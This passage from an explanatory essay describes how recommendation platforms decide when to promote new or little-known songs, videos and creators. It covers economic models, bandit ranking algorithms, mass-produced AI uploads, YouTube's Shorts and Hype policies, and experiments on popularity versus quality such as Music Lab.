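At release the share is zero, because everyone knows that no news could have arrived yet. It then rises because a recommendation is increasingly likely to reflect real news. The platform stops at about 35% because the remaining chance of finding a good film no longer justifies the burden on the people testing it. If users followed every recommendation, the platform could recommend the film to everyone from the start and reach the same stopping point in about a third of the time.

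A platform's recommendations are credible only if it has some source of evidence besides the users it needs to persuade. Without one, it could never get exploration started. Che and Hörner give the example of the music service Pandora, whose musicologists classify songs by about 450 attributes. Such research replaces some user trials and makes users more willing to take part in the rest.

When users have different tastes and the platform knows their types, the best policy recommends an item first to the people most likely to enjoy it and later to others. Exploration is also easier if users do not know how long an item has been out, especially if it stays relevant for a long time, so a song should be easier to test than a news headline. Pandey and colleagues proposed randomly promoting unseen web pages in search results. Che and Hörner see this as a version of their own policy, but add that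 such promotion must be rare enough for searchers to keep trusting the results.

Their conclusions depend on what users can do and what the platform knows. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015), an earlier version of the same work, also considers users who can wait for others to go first. The platform then does best to withhold recommendations for a while, recommend the item widely for a short time and then taper off. If the platform cannot observe how much each user minds a bad film, full transparency can be the best policy.

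The model also fits a two-hour film better than a feed of short videos. A feed plays the next video automatically, and a bad one wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time. Viewers can still leave the service, but the platform doesn't have to persuade them to watch each video. How much the platform explores therefore depends less on users' willingness than on its own interests.

### Whether over-recommending deceives users

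In Che and Hörner's main model, users know how the platform behaves, so an untested recommendation doesn't deceive them, even though the paper's term for it is "spam". In the example with 100 films, users expect half of their recommendations to be good, and half are, but they don't know which ones are tests. Che and Hörner compare this with a clinical trial, where patients don't know whether they are getting the new treatment or a placebo.

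Unlike patients in a trial, who have agreed to take part, most users of a platform have never heard of its exploration policy. Che and Hörner also analyse a version with naive users, who follow every recommendation. The best policy then begins by recommending a new item to everybody. Sceptical users ignore the recommendation, while naive users try the item and risk finding it bad. A policy that maximises total welfare can therefore place the early risk on the users who understand the policy least.

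A platform could meet much of this objection by disclosing its policy, for example by announcing that about one recommendation in ten is a new item on trial. It would not have to label the individual items, which users in the model would skip if they were labeled. But the announcement would be hard to check, and the platform would always have an incentive to test slightly more than it had promised. Regular users may also recover their losses, because each tests a few items and benefits from other people's tests of many more, but occasional visitors have no assurance of this.

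### Employers who hire known mediocrities

In these models, one platform collects the information and uses it for everyone's benefit. Discovery is harder to fund when competitors can also use the information. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, studies this problem in labour markets where talent shows only on the job and then becomes public knowledge.

Suppose a film studio can cast a known actor, who adds 60 to a film's takings, or a novice. One novice in ten would add 150 and the others 40, so a novice adds 51 on average. For a single film, the known actor adds 9 more on average. But a newly discovered star would add 90 more than the known actor to every later film. If a career lasts four more films, trying a novice costs 9 and brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 4 × 90 = 36.

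The studio still casts the known actor because, once a novice becomes a star, rival studios bid up the star's pay until the studio that took the risk keeps none of the extra 90. A long contract would solve the problem, as would having novices pay for a first chance. Terviö assumes that workers cannot commit to a contract that long and cannot afford to pay. Firms then bid too much for experienced workers, and too many mediocre people keep jobs that would be better used to try out novices.

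Some evidence suggests that this happens. Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, used four decades of performance records to estimate the ability experienced workers had shown by the time a new employer hired them. More than a fifth were worse than the average recent novice, and by a stricter standard about 40% were mediocre. This fits Terviö's model, but employers might also choose familiar people because they dislike risk.

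Terviö's model applies only partly to platforms. Creators already pay for much of their own trial, because they make their songs and videos before anyone has agreed to show them. They lack attention, and a trial showing costs a platform far less than a studio spends on a film. A large platform also benefits from every later showing on its own service, whereas a studio has to bid again for the star it discovered.

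Some of the gains from discovery still go to creators and rival platforms. Follower counts are usually public, so rivals can see which creators to recruit. A creator who has become famous can also ask for a larger share of the revenue or take the audience to another service. When music services have similar catalogues, one service can find a good song and the others can then recommend it without running their own trials. Terviö's mechanism should therefore be weakest on a dominant platform with exclusive content and strongest where several services share the same catalogue.

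### Ratings, rankings and barriers to entry

New firms can also stay out of a market because they expect nobody to find them. Vellodi (2018), in *Ratings Design and Barriers to Entry*, models a platform that turns customers' reviews into ratings. If the ratings use every review, customers concentrate on the top-rated firms, new firms get few customers and reviews, and fewer enter. Vellodi finds that the platform can do better by suppressing some reviews of firms that already have high ratings, because customers then spread out and entry becomes more attractive. As in Che and Hörner's model, the platform encourages discovery by withholding information, but here it makes the top firms less conspicuous without promoting anyone.

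*Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) describes similar effects on competition between sellers. A recommender with popularity bias can concentrate a market on one or two products per category. Sellers at the top may then raise prices or spend less on quality, and investors have less reason to fund new products that the system is unlikely to recommend. Variety shrinks if the makers of niche products give up.

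If a challenger can realistically win the top position, it may offer lower prices and better quality to do so than it would under an unbiased system, although Fletcher and colleagues still expect higher prices on average. Recommending very similar products to the same person can also intensify price competition. Fletcher and colleagues reason mostly from first principles, with support from a few simulations and theoretical models, so the size of these effects is uncertain. They also note that physical shops stock a limited range, so a biased recommender may still give small sellers a better chance than a shop would.

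### Creators who leave

A platform can also lose creators it already knows are good. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with three creators and three groups of users. The table shows how much each group values each creator.

| User group | Size | Creator 1 (broad appeal) | Creator 2 (niche) | Creator 3 (low quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
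| Group 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each user sees one creator. The best immediate choice is to show Creator 1 to the two large groups and Creator 2 to the small one, which gives every user a value of 0.9. But creators are likely to leave if they get less than about 10% of all showings. Creator 2 gets 10 of the 210 showings, or 4.8%, and leaves. The small group is then shown Creator 1, and its value per user falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

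The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum share of showings. This keeps Creator 2, but it also forces the platform to show Creator 3, whom almost nobody wants to see. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest setting the minimum in proportion to how much users value each creator. Creator 2 can then get the 21 showings needed, while Creator 3 is entitled to less than one.

The benefit goes almost entirely to the small group. With 10% as a sharp cut-off, total user value is 182 per round after Creator 2 has left. A proportional minimum raises it to about 183, because Group 3 gains 7 units and Group 2 loses 5.5 by watching Creator 2 some of the time. An equal minimum for everyone lowers the total to about 165, so by this measure users would do better if the platform let Creator 2 leave. The case for keeping Creator 2 therefore depends on fairness to the small group, or on benefits outside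 the calculation. For example, keeping Creator 2 might stop Group 3 from leaving the platform, or Creator 2 might improve with a larger audience.

This is an argument for supporting an unpopular creator the platform already knows a good deal about. The extra showings keep Creator 2 in business but are not meant to gather information. The proportional minimum requires good estimates of what users value. The platform lacks these for new creators, so it would need to explore first and then decide whom to support.

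Creators who stay may also neglect small groups, because they cannot see what all users want. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) simulated five creators who adjusted their content by trial and error to suit five equally large groups of users. Two creators ended up competing for the group with the most central taste, and two groups had no creator of their own. Yao and colleagues propose that the platform, which knows more about demand, should give creators more credit for satisfying users it serves badly. In a three-week live test on a short-video platform, this change raised engagement and content diversity.

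### Why a platform might explore anyway

Unlike the first listener in the two-song example, a platform also serves later listeners. A subscription service profits when its members keep finding things they enjoy, so it can gain later from exploration that makes some recommendations worse now. Che and Hörner argue that if platforms competed hard on membership fees, each would have to offer the level of exploration that is best for users over time. Live experiments suggest that exploration can benefit the platform, at least in some services.

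A platform may also have reason to influence what creators make. Qian and Jain (2024), in *Digital Content Creation*, model a platform that shares advertising revenue with creators. If the platform matches content to users' tastes alone, a creator can count on a certain audience even with mediocre work. If it sometimes recommends better content that fits a user's taste less closely, creators gain more from raising quality. They find that this can benefit the platform, creators and consumers at once.

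Their result supports recommending something other than the closest match, but not favouring creators because they are less popular. A platform has better evidence about the quality of established creators, so rewarding quality could easily send them even more users. *Quality-Variety Tradeoffs in Recommendation Systems on Content Platforms* examines what happens when creators also decide whether to join the platform. Emphasising quality more can then reduce the variety of content and the number of unexpected hits, and may leave consumers worse off. The outcome depends partly on how hard it is for creators to enter and how easily they can change what they make.

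### When private exploration is too low

A platform explores too little if it bears the loss from a trial but keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose trying a song loses 2 units and brings each later listener 1.5. Suppose also that the platform bears the full loss but keeps only a tenth of the benefit, because rivals copy its discoveries or the creator captures most of the gain. A song with a thousand potential listeners would still bring the platform 150 units, so the platform would try it. A song with ten potential listeners would bring users 15 units but the platform only 1.5, so the platform would not try it. Exploration would fall short mainly for little-known items with small potential audiences.

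The platform's time horizon matters in the same way. Managers who judge a change by a few weeks of data see all of its downside but miss most of its benefit, and ordinary A/B tests fail to measure part of the benefit that remains. Market power has two opposite effects. A dominant platform loses fewer of its discoveries to rivals, but it also has less reason to please users and creators who have nowhere else to go.

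Some platforms also profit from keeping newcomers out. Fletcher and colleagues note that a platform may earn higher fees when sellers face little competition, prefer suppliers who leave it a larger margin, or favour its own products. Some music services guarantee minimum payments to the three major record companies, which gives them a reason to favour those companies' music over independent music. Such incentives could also lead a platform to promote obscure content. If unknown musicians accept lower royalties, a service can save money by playing more of their songs, whether or not listeners like them.

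## Algorithms that give less-seen items a chance

A platform that wants to show more of its less popular items must design its ranking rule to do so, and different rules help different items. Suppose a music service is choosing among three songs. Song A has 800 likes from 10,000 showings, song B has 1 like from 20, and song C has 200 likes from 10,000. Ranking by like rate puts A first with 8%, B second with 5% and C last with 2%. B and C are both far less popular than A, but the service has strong evidence that C is worse and almost no evidence about B.

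### A penalty for popularity

The simplest rule subtracts points from popular items:

score = like rate − λ × (likes ÷ likes of the most popular song)

λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 4 percentage points, A loses all 4, C loses 1 and B loses almost nothing. B then overtakes A, and C's distance from A shrinks from 6 points to 3. If λ is 10 points, C overtakes A as well. Each time the service then plays C instead of A, it gets 0.06 fewer likes on average, and after 10,000 showings of C, one more adds little information.

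A penalty makes more sense as a correction for conformity bias. Suppose visible play counts add 3 points to A's like rate and less than 1 point to C's. Subtracting those amounts gives a fairer comparison, and A still ranks above C. But the platform first has to measure how much the counts affect like rates, because a penalty much larger than that effect gives C an advantage for being disliked.

Researchers have seldom tested whether such corrections keep working as the feedback loop continues. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or with live users. They cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed after many rounds. More than half of the 24 studies measured only performance, such as clicks, not whether the results became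 fairer.

### Reserved slots, random showings and exposure floors

A reserved slot limits the help to items that pass an entry test. In the version that Su and colleagues tested, the platform fills most places as usual and keeps some for fresh or tail videos:

reserved place = the highest-scoring item that is less than X days old or has fewer than Y positive reactions

A separate nominator finds videos similar to those the user has watched, and the ordinary ranking model ranks them. Once a video has received a set number of positive reactions, it leaves the scheme and competes with all other videos. In a live experiment, this increased the number of videos that later gained an audience.

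The entry test measures popularity by counting positive reactions. With a cut-off of 100 likes, B qualifies and C does not, but both qualify with a cut-off of 500. Even the lower cut-off would admit an old song with 50 likes from 10,000 showings, although the service has nothing more to learn about it. A test that counted showings would exclude that song.

Under the ε-greedy rule, the service plays a random song from the whole catalogue with a small probability ε, and otherwise plays the song with the best estimate. Songs need no entry test for these random showings. Because every song has the same known chance of being picked, data from the random showings represent the whole catalogue fairly. But C gets as many of these showings as B, and in a large catalogue each song gets very few. If a service has a million songs and ten million showings a day, setting ε to 1% gives it 100,000 random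 showings a day, or one for every ten songs. A new song would then wait about 200 days to get 20 of them.

An exposure floor gives every item a fixed number of showings, n₀, and then stops:

- if the item has had fewer than n₀ showings, show it first
- otherwise, rank it by its like rate

With a floor of 100, B gets 80 more showings and C gets none. If listeners really like B 5% of the time, those 80 showings produce 2.4 fewer likes than playing A would. The rule's weakness is that it abruptly stops helping a song at 100 showings. A song that 8% of listeners would like gets four likes or fewer in its first 100 showings about 9% of the time. It then looks at best half as good as A, and under a strict ranking it would have no chance to recover.

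### Upper confidence bounds

Bandit algorithms avoid the sudden end because their bonus for uncertain items shrinks as evidence comes in. One family ranks items by an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how good each could still be. A standard version is

score = like rate + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where n is the number of showings the item has had and t is the total for all items. With the three songs, t is 20,020. The bonus is about 4.5 percentage points for A and C and about 100 points for B, so B comes first and C stays behind A.

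This bonus is very large. If B's like rate stayed at 5%, the service would play it about 3,600 times before A returned to the top. The bonus is this large because the formula allows for extreme bad luck and doesn't account for the fact that like rates for songs are usually low. A version with a smaller bonus adds two standard errors to each like rate, which gives 8.5% for A, 14.7% for B and 2.3% for C. B still comes first, but A would return to the top after about 150 plays.

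Both versions rank the songs the same way for every listener until new data arrive. Su and colleagues note that large platforms typically export a new model once or a few times a day. If the scores change only then, B could rank first for everyone for hours because of one like. The service would collect far more data than it needed on B and none on other new songs.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling spreads the trials out by adding chance. For each song, the service keeps a probability distribution over the song's true like rate. On every visit it draws one value from each distribution and plays the song with the highest draw. For likes, the usual choice is the beta distribution:

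draw for a song ~ Beta(a + likes, b + showings without a like)

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the prior, which is what the service assumes about a song before anyone has heard it. They have the same effect as starting the song's record with *a* imaginary likes and *b* imaginary showings that got no like.

Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every like rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable. With this prior, B's draw comes from Beta(2, 20) and beats A about 49% of the time if A's rate is fixed at 8%. C's draw comes from Beta(201, 9801), which is so narrow that 8% is more than 40 standard deviations above its mean. In practice, C never wins. Thompson sampling therefore moves B up without moving C, unlike the popularity penalty.

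The figure of 49% depends heavily on the prior, though. A uniform prior implies that 92% of new songs are better than A, which no music service would believe. Suppose past uploads show that listeners like the average new song 3% of the time and that few songs are far from that average, which a Beta(3, 97) prior describes. B's draw then comes from Beta(4, 116) and beats A about 1.2% of the time. A song that nobody had heard would have the same chance, because one like in 20 showings is close to what the service would have expected.

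How much new songs vary in quality matters as well as their average. The table adds a third prior, in which new songs still have an average like rate of 3% but vary more in quality.

| Prior | Average like rate of new songs | Share of new songs above 8% | Chance that B's draw beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 92% | 49% |
| Beta(1, 32.3) | 3% | 6.7% | 7% |
| Beta(3, 97) | 3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

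In the two realistic rows, B's chance is close to the share of new songs that are better than A. The algorithm therefore gives a stronger reason to favour little-known items when new uploads are more often good. It gives no reason to favour an item merely because it is unpopular. Even assuming that most uploads are excellent would not help C, because the results of its 10,000 showings outweigh any reasonable assumption.

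### Predicting quality from content

A service that can estimate a song's quality from its content can use different priors for different new songs. Suppose songs that resemble B have an average like rate of 6%, and the service gives this estimate the same weight as before by using a prior of Beta(6, 94). B's chance of beating A rises from 1.2% to about 15%. If similar songs average 1%, B's chance falls to about 0.06%. A good content model reduces the number of trial showings needed because the service can give most of them to songs with a realistic chance of success.

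The nominator of Su and colleagues, which looks for fresh videos similar to a user's past viewing, does part of this job. Similarity predicts whether a video fits a user's interests better than it predicts whether the video is good, since a dull cooking video and an excellent one share a topic. A content model also learns from the log of past showings. If the service has rarely shown a certain style of music, the model will predict poorly for that style, and songs that resemble earlier hits will get most of the trials.

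### Adding uncertainty to a deep ranking model

Counting likes for each song works for three songs, but a large platform usually gets its estimates for each user from a deep neural network. Such a network gives one score per item but no measure of its uncertainty. Su and colleagues added that measure with a neural linear bandit, which applies Thompson sampling to the last step of the network. Their network predicts whether a user will watch a video to the end.

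1. The network turns the features of the user and the video into a list of 128 numbers, φ. The ordinary model multiplies them by learned weights β and converts the result, φᵀβ, into a probability.
2. During training, the system also builds a matrix M, which adds up φφᵀ over all the logged showings. M records how often the log contains each combination of features.
3. For a new pair of user and video, the system calculates the variance v = σ² φᵀM⁻¹φ. It is small if the log contains many similar cases and large if it contains few.
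4. The system draws a value from a normal distribution with mean φᵀβ and variance v, converts it into a probability and ranks the video by the result.

Suppose φ had three numbers, one for each song, with a 1 for the song being scored and 0 for the others. M would then hold the number of times each song had been shown, and the variance for a song would be σ² divided by its count. With σ² = 10, the value Su and colleagues chose, about two thirds of B's draws would fall between 2.5% and 9.6%, and B's draw would exceed A's 8% about 24% of the time. C's draws would stay close to 2%.

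The method adds little work to an existing system. Inverting M takes the most computation, so Su and colleagues did it once per training run instead of after every showing. They took the mean from the model they already had. To set σ², they trained five versions of the model and chose a value that made the uncertainty roughly match the disagreement among them.

In a real system, videos share features, so a video uploaded a minute ago can have a fairly certain score if it resembles thousands of others, and an old video can have an uncertain one if it is unusual. Su and colleagues measured how closely the uncertainty followed a video's age and popularity, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.35 for age and −0.26 for popularity, and the five-model check gave about −0.3 for both. The model therefore tended to be less certain about new and unpopular videos, but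 the relationship was weak. Boosting every unpopular video would often promote videos whose appeal the model could already predict, and it would miss popular videos that had not been shown to certain kinds of user.

The measure misses some errors, because the model can be confidently wrong about a video if its features do not capture what makes that video good. The bandit also works at the ranking stage, so it can only promote videos that a retrieval system has already nominated. Reserved slots with their own nominator address that second problem, so the two methods can complement each other.

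### Comparing creators in pairs

All these rules affect how often a newcomer is shown, but the order in which users see creators can matter too. Someone who has just discovered an excellent guitar teacher has little reason to follow a merely good one. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which all users agree on which creators are better. Each user sees one creator at a time and follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. In this model, an outcome is fair to the fifth-best creator, for example, if at most four others have as many followers or more.

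Showing creators in every possible order to equal numbers of users would make the outcome fair to all of them, but ten creators have 3.6 million possible orders. Jaoua and colleagues therefore control only the first two showings. They divide users into equal groups, one for each ordered pair of creators, so one group sees X then Y and another sees Y then X. With three creators and one user per group, the best creator ends up with four followers, the second with three and the third with two. After the first two showings, the platform can use any other algorithm.

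In 20,000 simulations of 100 creators and 49,500 users, each creator got a fair outcome at least 80% of the time with ordered pairs. Without them, the worst-treated creator got a fair outcome in 57% of runs if the system recommended by popularity and 58% if it recommended at random. Random recommendations hardly helped because they balance only on average how often each creator appears, and they ignore which better creators a user has already seen. The two controlled rounds did not lower user satisfaction.

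The method needs many more users when they make more mistakes. A formula that Jaoua and colleagues prove implies that each group needs about 22 users if people judge correctly 90% of the time, or about 218,000 users in total for 100 creators. If they are right only 60% of the time, each group needs 1,480 users and the total rises to nearly 15 million.

The method also has to start early. Jaoua and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 film noir titles from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and gave the simulated users part of the real rating history. The advantage disappeared once the history included about 5% of the ratings. With more history, ranking by popularity gave fairer results, because many users already followed something better and ignored the films being tested. Jaoua and colleagues suggest using people who have just joined a platform to judge items.

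### More uploads, more trials

Guaranteeing each upload a minimum number of showings gives people a reason to upload more. With a minimum of 100 showings, someone who generates 1,000 songs in an afternoon gets 100,000 showings even if nobody likes any of them. A limit per account doesn't help much if the same person can open more accounts. Deleting a failed song and uploading it again also gets it another 100 showings.

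Thompson sampling is also vulnerable to this tactic. With the Beta(3, 97) prior, a single song like B beats A in only 1.2% of draws. But if 100 such songs compete with A for one place, the chance that at least one beats it is about 70%, so a flood of mediocre uploads can push A aside most of the time. A reserved slot is safer here because it caps the total share of showings that goes to trials.

A platform can also pool evidence by creator. If listeners ignored an account's last 50 songs, the next one can start with a lower prior and get fewer trials. New accounts have no record, so they start from the average for new accounts. People who open accounts in bulk lower that average, so honest newcomers get fewer trials too. Checking the identity of new uploaders would reduce the problem but make it harder to start uploading.

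### AI-generated videos on a Chinese platform

Generative AI makes content easy to mass-produce. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users after it gave creators its own AI video tool. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of active creators in the platform's Local Life channel used the tool, and AI-generated videos made up about 30% of uploads there.

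To compare AI-generated and human-made content, Shi and colleagues paired 2,497 creators who had just started using the AI tool with creators who had not but had similar follower counts, earlier uploads and earlier views. Over two months, the AI users typically uploaded about four more videos but got about the same total number of views. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, people were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video than a human-made one for at least seven seconds (or to the end, if it was shorter). They were also 2.7 points less likely to finish the AI videos, even though those were about half as long on average.

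The recommender reduced the effect of the extra AI videos. In 178,854 matched pairs, the AI videos typically got 59 fewer showings than the videos they were paired with and reached 90% of their first month's total two days sooner. When the supply of AI videos rose, new ones tended to get less exposure afterwards, and a larger share of them stayed at ten views or fewer. Creators gained much less total engagement from adding AI videos than from adding human-made ones. Viewers' watch time across the whole channel did not fall. An algorithm based on the whole population's reactions showed fewer AI videos than one based on each individual's reactions.

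The study is observational and covers only one channel and one official tool, so its findings may not apply to people who run hundreds of accounts. The labels are also imperfect: a commercial detector flagged 69% of a sample of labelled AI videos and 24% of a sample of unlabelled ones. Some of the "human-made" videos were probably AI-generated, so the measured differences would be smaller than the real ones.

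The recommender held back AI videos by cutting their showings once viewers lost interest, and a guaranteed minimum number of showings would prevent it from doing so during the trial. A minimum of 100 showings is larger than the typical gap of 59 between the two kinds of video. Extra exposure for creators with few followers would not have distinguished between the two kinds either, since the matched creators in both groups averaged about 15 followers. If easily made uploads lower the share of new videos that are good, they also weaken the case for giving trials to other new videos.

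### YouTube's change in favour of original Shorts

In October 2026, YouTube announced that its recommendations for Shorts, its short videos, would give more priority to original content and reduce the reach of re-uploads. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, links the change to YouTube's existing spam policy. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) notes that Meta and X had recently made similar changes.

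YouTube's rule applies to channels that mainly repost other people's videos without significant changes. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube judges the channel as a whole and gives no threshold or start date. Instagram looks at an account's posts over the past 30 days and lets the owner check the result. Borrowed clips can still do well on YouTube if the creator adds commentary or editing. According to Oberoi (2026), in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*, creators who cut clips from their own longer videos will probably not lose reach.

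Judging whole channels pools evidence by creator, so a copier doesn't get a fresh start with every upload, but they can still open a new channel. The rule also doesn't address AI-generated videos that are original but dull, because it is based on where a video came from, not on whether anyone wants to watch it.

YouTube may also have encouraged creators to upload more by favouring new Shorts over older ones. Search Engine Journal reported that analysts had seen this pattern across channels of very different sizes, though YouTube had not confirmed any change. One critic quoted in Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* called the apparent change "a massive overcorrection" that hurt almost every creator. Favouring new videos is a crude way to explore. It helps a video on its first day, when the platform knows little about it, but takes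 showings away from older videos that have proved their worth. Creators then have to keep uploading to stay visible.

### Platform rules for small creators

Some platforms openly favour small creators. Fortune (2021) reported that the Chinese video app Kuaishou used an algorithm that pushed videos from less popular users onto its featured pages, and that this helped it grow in smaller cities and rural areas. Kuaishou says in its 2022 corporate social responsibility report (*2022 年度企业社会责任报告*) that more than 20 million people earned income on the app that year, which it credits partly to its "inclusive" distribution of traffic. The report does not compare this with what people would have earned under another algorithm.

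The blog Pandayoo describes Kuaishou's approach using a Gini coefficient of attention, which is 0 if every creator gets the same amount of attention and 1 if a single creator gets all of it. Limiting the coefficient prevents extreme concentration, but the coefficient does not depend on why a creator has a small audience, so a platform can lower it by giving more views to the makers of either B or C.

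YouTube's Hype feature lets viewers choose which videos to promote. According to YouTube's *Hype a video*, viewers can "hype" up to three long videos a week for free. The videos must be no more than seven days old and come from channels with between 500 and 500,000 subscribers. Each hype gives the video points, and the videos with the most points appear on a public list for the country. A hype is worth 7,500 points for a channel with 500 subscribers and 50 points for one with 500,000. YouTube added this bonus for small channels after hearing concerns that they could not compete, according to YouTube's *Hype* (2024).

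The bonus only partly offsets the advantage of size. One fan of the smallest eligible channel counts as much as 150 fans of the largest, but the largest has 1,000 times as many subscribers. If the same share of each channel's subscribers hyped its video, the largest would still get nearly seven times as many points.

The bonus also depends only on subscriber numbers, so it doesn't distinguish a channel that viewers have barely seen from one that many have seen and ignored. Voting partly corrects for this, because viewers have only three free hypes a week and are unlikely to use one on a video they found dull. But a channel needs fans before it can collect any hypes, and channels with fewer than 500 subscribers cannot take part. That minimum keeps out accounts opened in bulk, but also the newcomers YouTube knows least about.

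Hype began as a separate list, and in 2024 YouTube said that hyping would not influence recommendations or search results. YouTube's *Hype goes global!*, which announced the feature in 39 countries, also announced a badge for hyped videos and a filter in the Home feed. Google's *Hype* says that videos on the list may also be promoted in that feed. YouTube is now testing paid hypes in Brazil and Turkey, with limits on purchases. Paid hypes let a creator's supporters, or the creator's own friends, buy a place on the list, and the small-creator bonus gives each purchase the most weight for the smallest channels.

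## Tests of how well popularity tracks quality

Voting schemes such as Hype help a platform find good videos only if people vote for what they like and not for what already has votes. Nobody can tell from a chart which happened, because each song or video has only one history. A hit may have been the best song of its year or merely lucky. To separate quality from luck, researchers have built small artificial markets in which the same songs compete several times, and have given randomly chosen items on real websites a head start.

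### Eight charts for the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known of these markets, a website called Music Lab. The site attracted 14,341 people, mostly through another site for American teenagers. They could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate it, and download it.

The software assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds were eight separate runs of the same market. Downloads in the independent group served as the measure of quality because participants there didn't know what others had chosen.

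Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different people. The first run showed the songs in random order, and the second showed them in a list with the most-downloaded song at the top. The table uses figures from Salganik and Watts (2009). The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads were spread across songs.

| | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, sorted list |
|---|---|---|
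| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song in the middle | about 7% | about 5% |

Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular in every world. It also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's market shares in two different worlds. Luck alone would produce some gap, since each world recorded only about 20 downloads per song. To estimate that gap, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the random order, but that difference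 fell just short of statistical significance.

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. The market share of the best songs was the hardest to predict, because a good song might become a huge hit in one world and do only fairly well in another.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that visible counts change outcomes, but weaker evidence of how much they do so outside the experiment. The typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none, nobody could talk to friends about the music, and no label paid for advertising. Such differences led Salganik and colleagues to expect stronger social influence in real markets.

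A smaller repeat with 2,930 older and more international participants gave similar inequality. Success was somewhat more predictable, perhaps because these people each listened to twice as many songs, so they missed fewer good ones. They also liked different music. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half of six of the eight sorted-list worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Its quality depended on the audience, and a service that had tested it only on teenagers would have dropped it.

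### Counts changed what people tried

Participants at Music Lab decided which songs to play and whether to download them. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the counts influenced only the first decision. The raw totals fit this conclusion. With the sorted list, people who could see the counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% in the independent group.

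In the repeat with older participants, the figures were 19% and 14%. Krumme and colleagues' result suggests a reason for the gap. If counts don't sway people once a song is playing, those who saw them must have been choosing better songs to play. A popularity ranking can therefore help each listener even while it exaggerates small differences between songs.

Downloads per listen are a better measure of quality than total downloads, because the crowd mainly affects the number of listens. Even the independent group's downloads didn't depend only on the music, since those listeners chose what to play by its name. A band called Hydraulic Sandwich may have had an advantage over one called Undo.

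### An upside-down chart

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some listeners false download counts. They let a chart form in the usual way and then inverted it in two worlds, so that the least popular of the 48 songs appeared at the top with the leader's download count. The study had 12,207 participants.

For most songs the false popularity became partly real, and songs that moved up collected more downloads than they would have otherwise. But the very best songs recovered. The relationship between quality and popularity weakened, and people downloaded fewer songs in total.

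A later reanalysis makes the recovery look more general. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, paired each song with the one whose download count it had received. The inversion had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the better song gained ground in both worlds. Among the second half of listeners, the song that had originally ranked first already got more downloads than the one that had originally ranked last (99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other), even though it had started at the bottom of a page that people had to scroll down.

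These two readings of the same data are compatible. Suppose a weak song would normally get 20 downloads for every 80 that a strong one gets, and a false chart shows it ahead by 90 to 10. If the next hundred downloads split evenly, the weak song gets 50 instead of 20, but its share of the chart total falls from 90% to 70%. Salganik and Watts compared the outcome with the downloads the songs would normally get, while van de Rijt compared it with the false lead.

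The inversion also comes closer than anything else in these experiments to promoting songs because they are unpopular. Listeners had already been able to choose those songs and had mostly preferred others, and putting them on top reduced the number of songs that people wanted to keep. Part of the loss may have come from the false counts, which a platform could avoid by only reordering its list.

### One vote at random

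Experiments in artificial markets don't show whether a little luck matters on a working website. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The software gave some new comments one up-vote, some one down-vote and the rest no vote.

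One up-vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. The bias lasted through the five months of the study (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014). A down-vote had no lasting effect on the average score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed it while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. He and his co-authors found little sign that the votes attracted a different kind of reader, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

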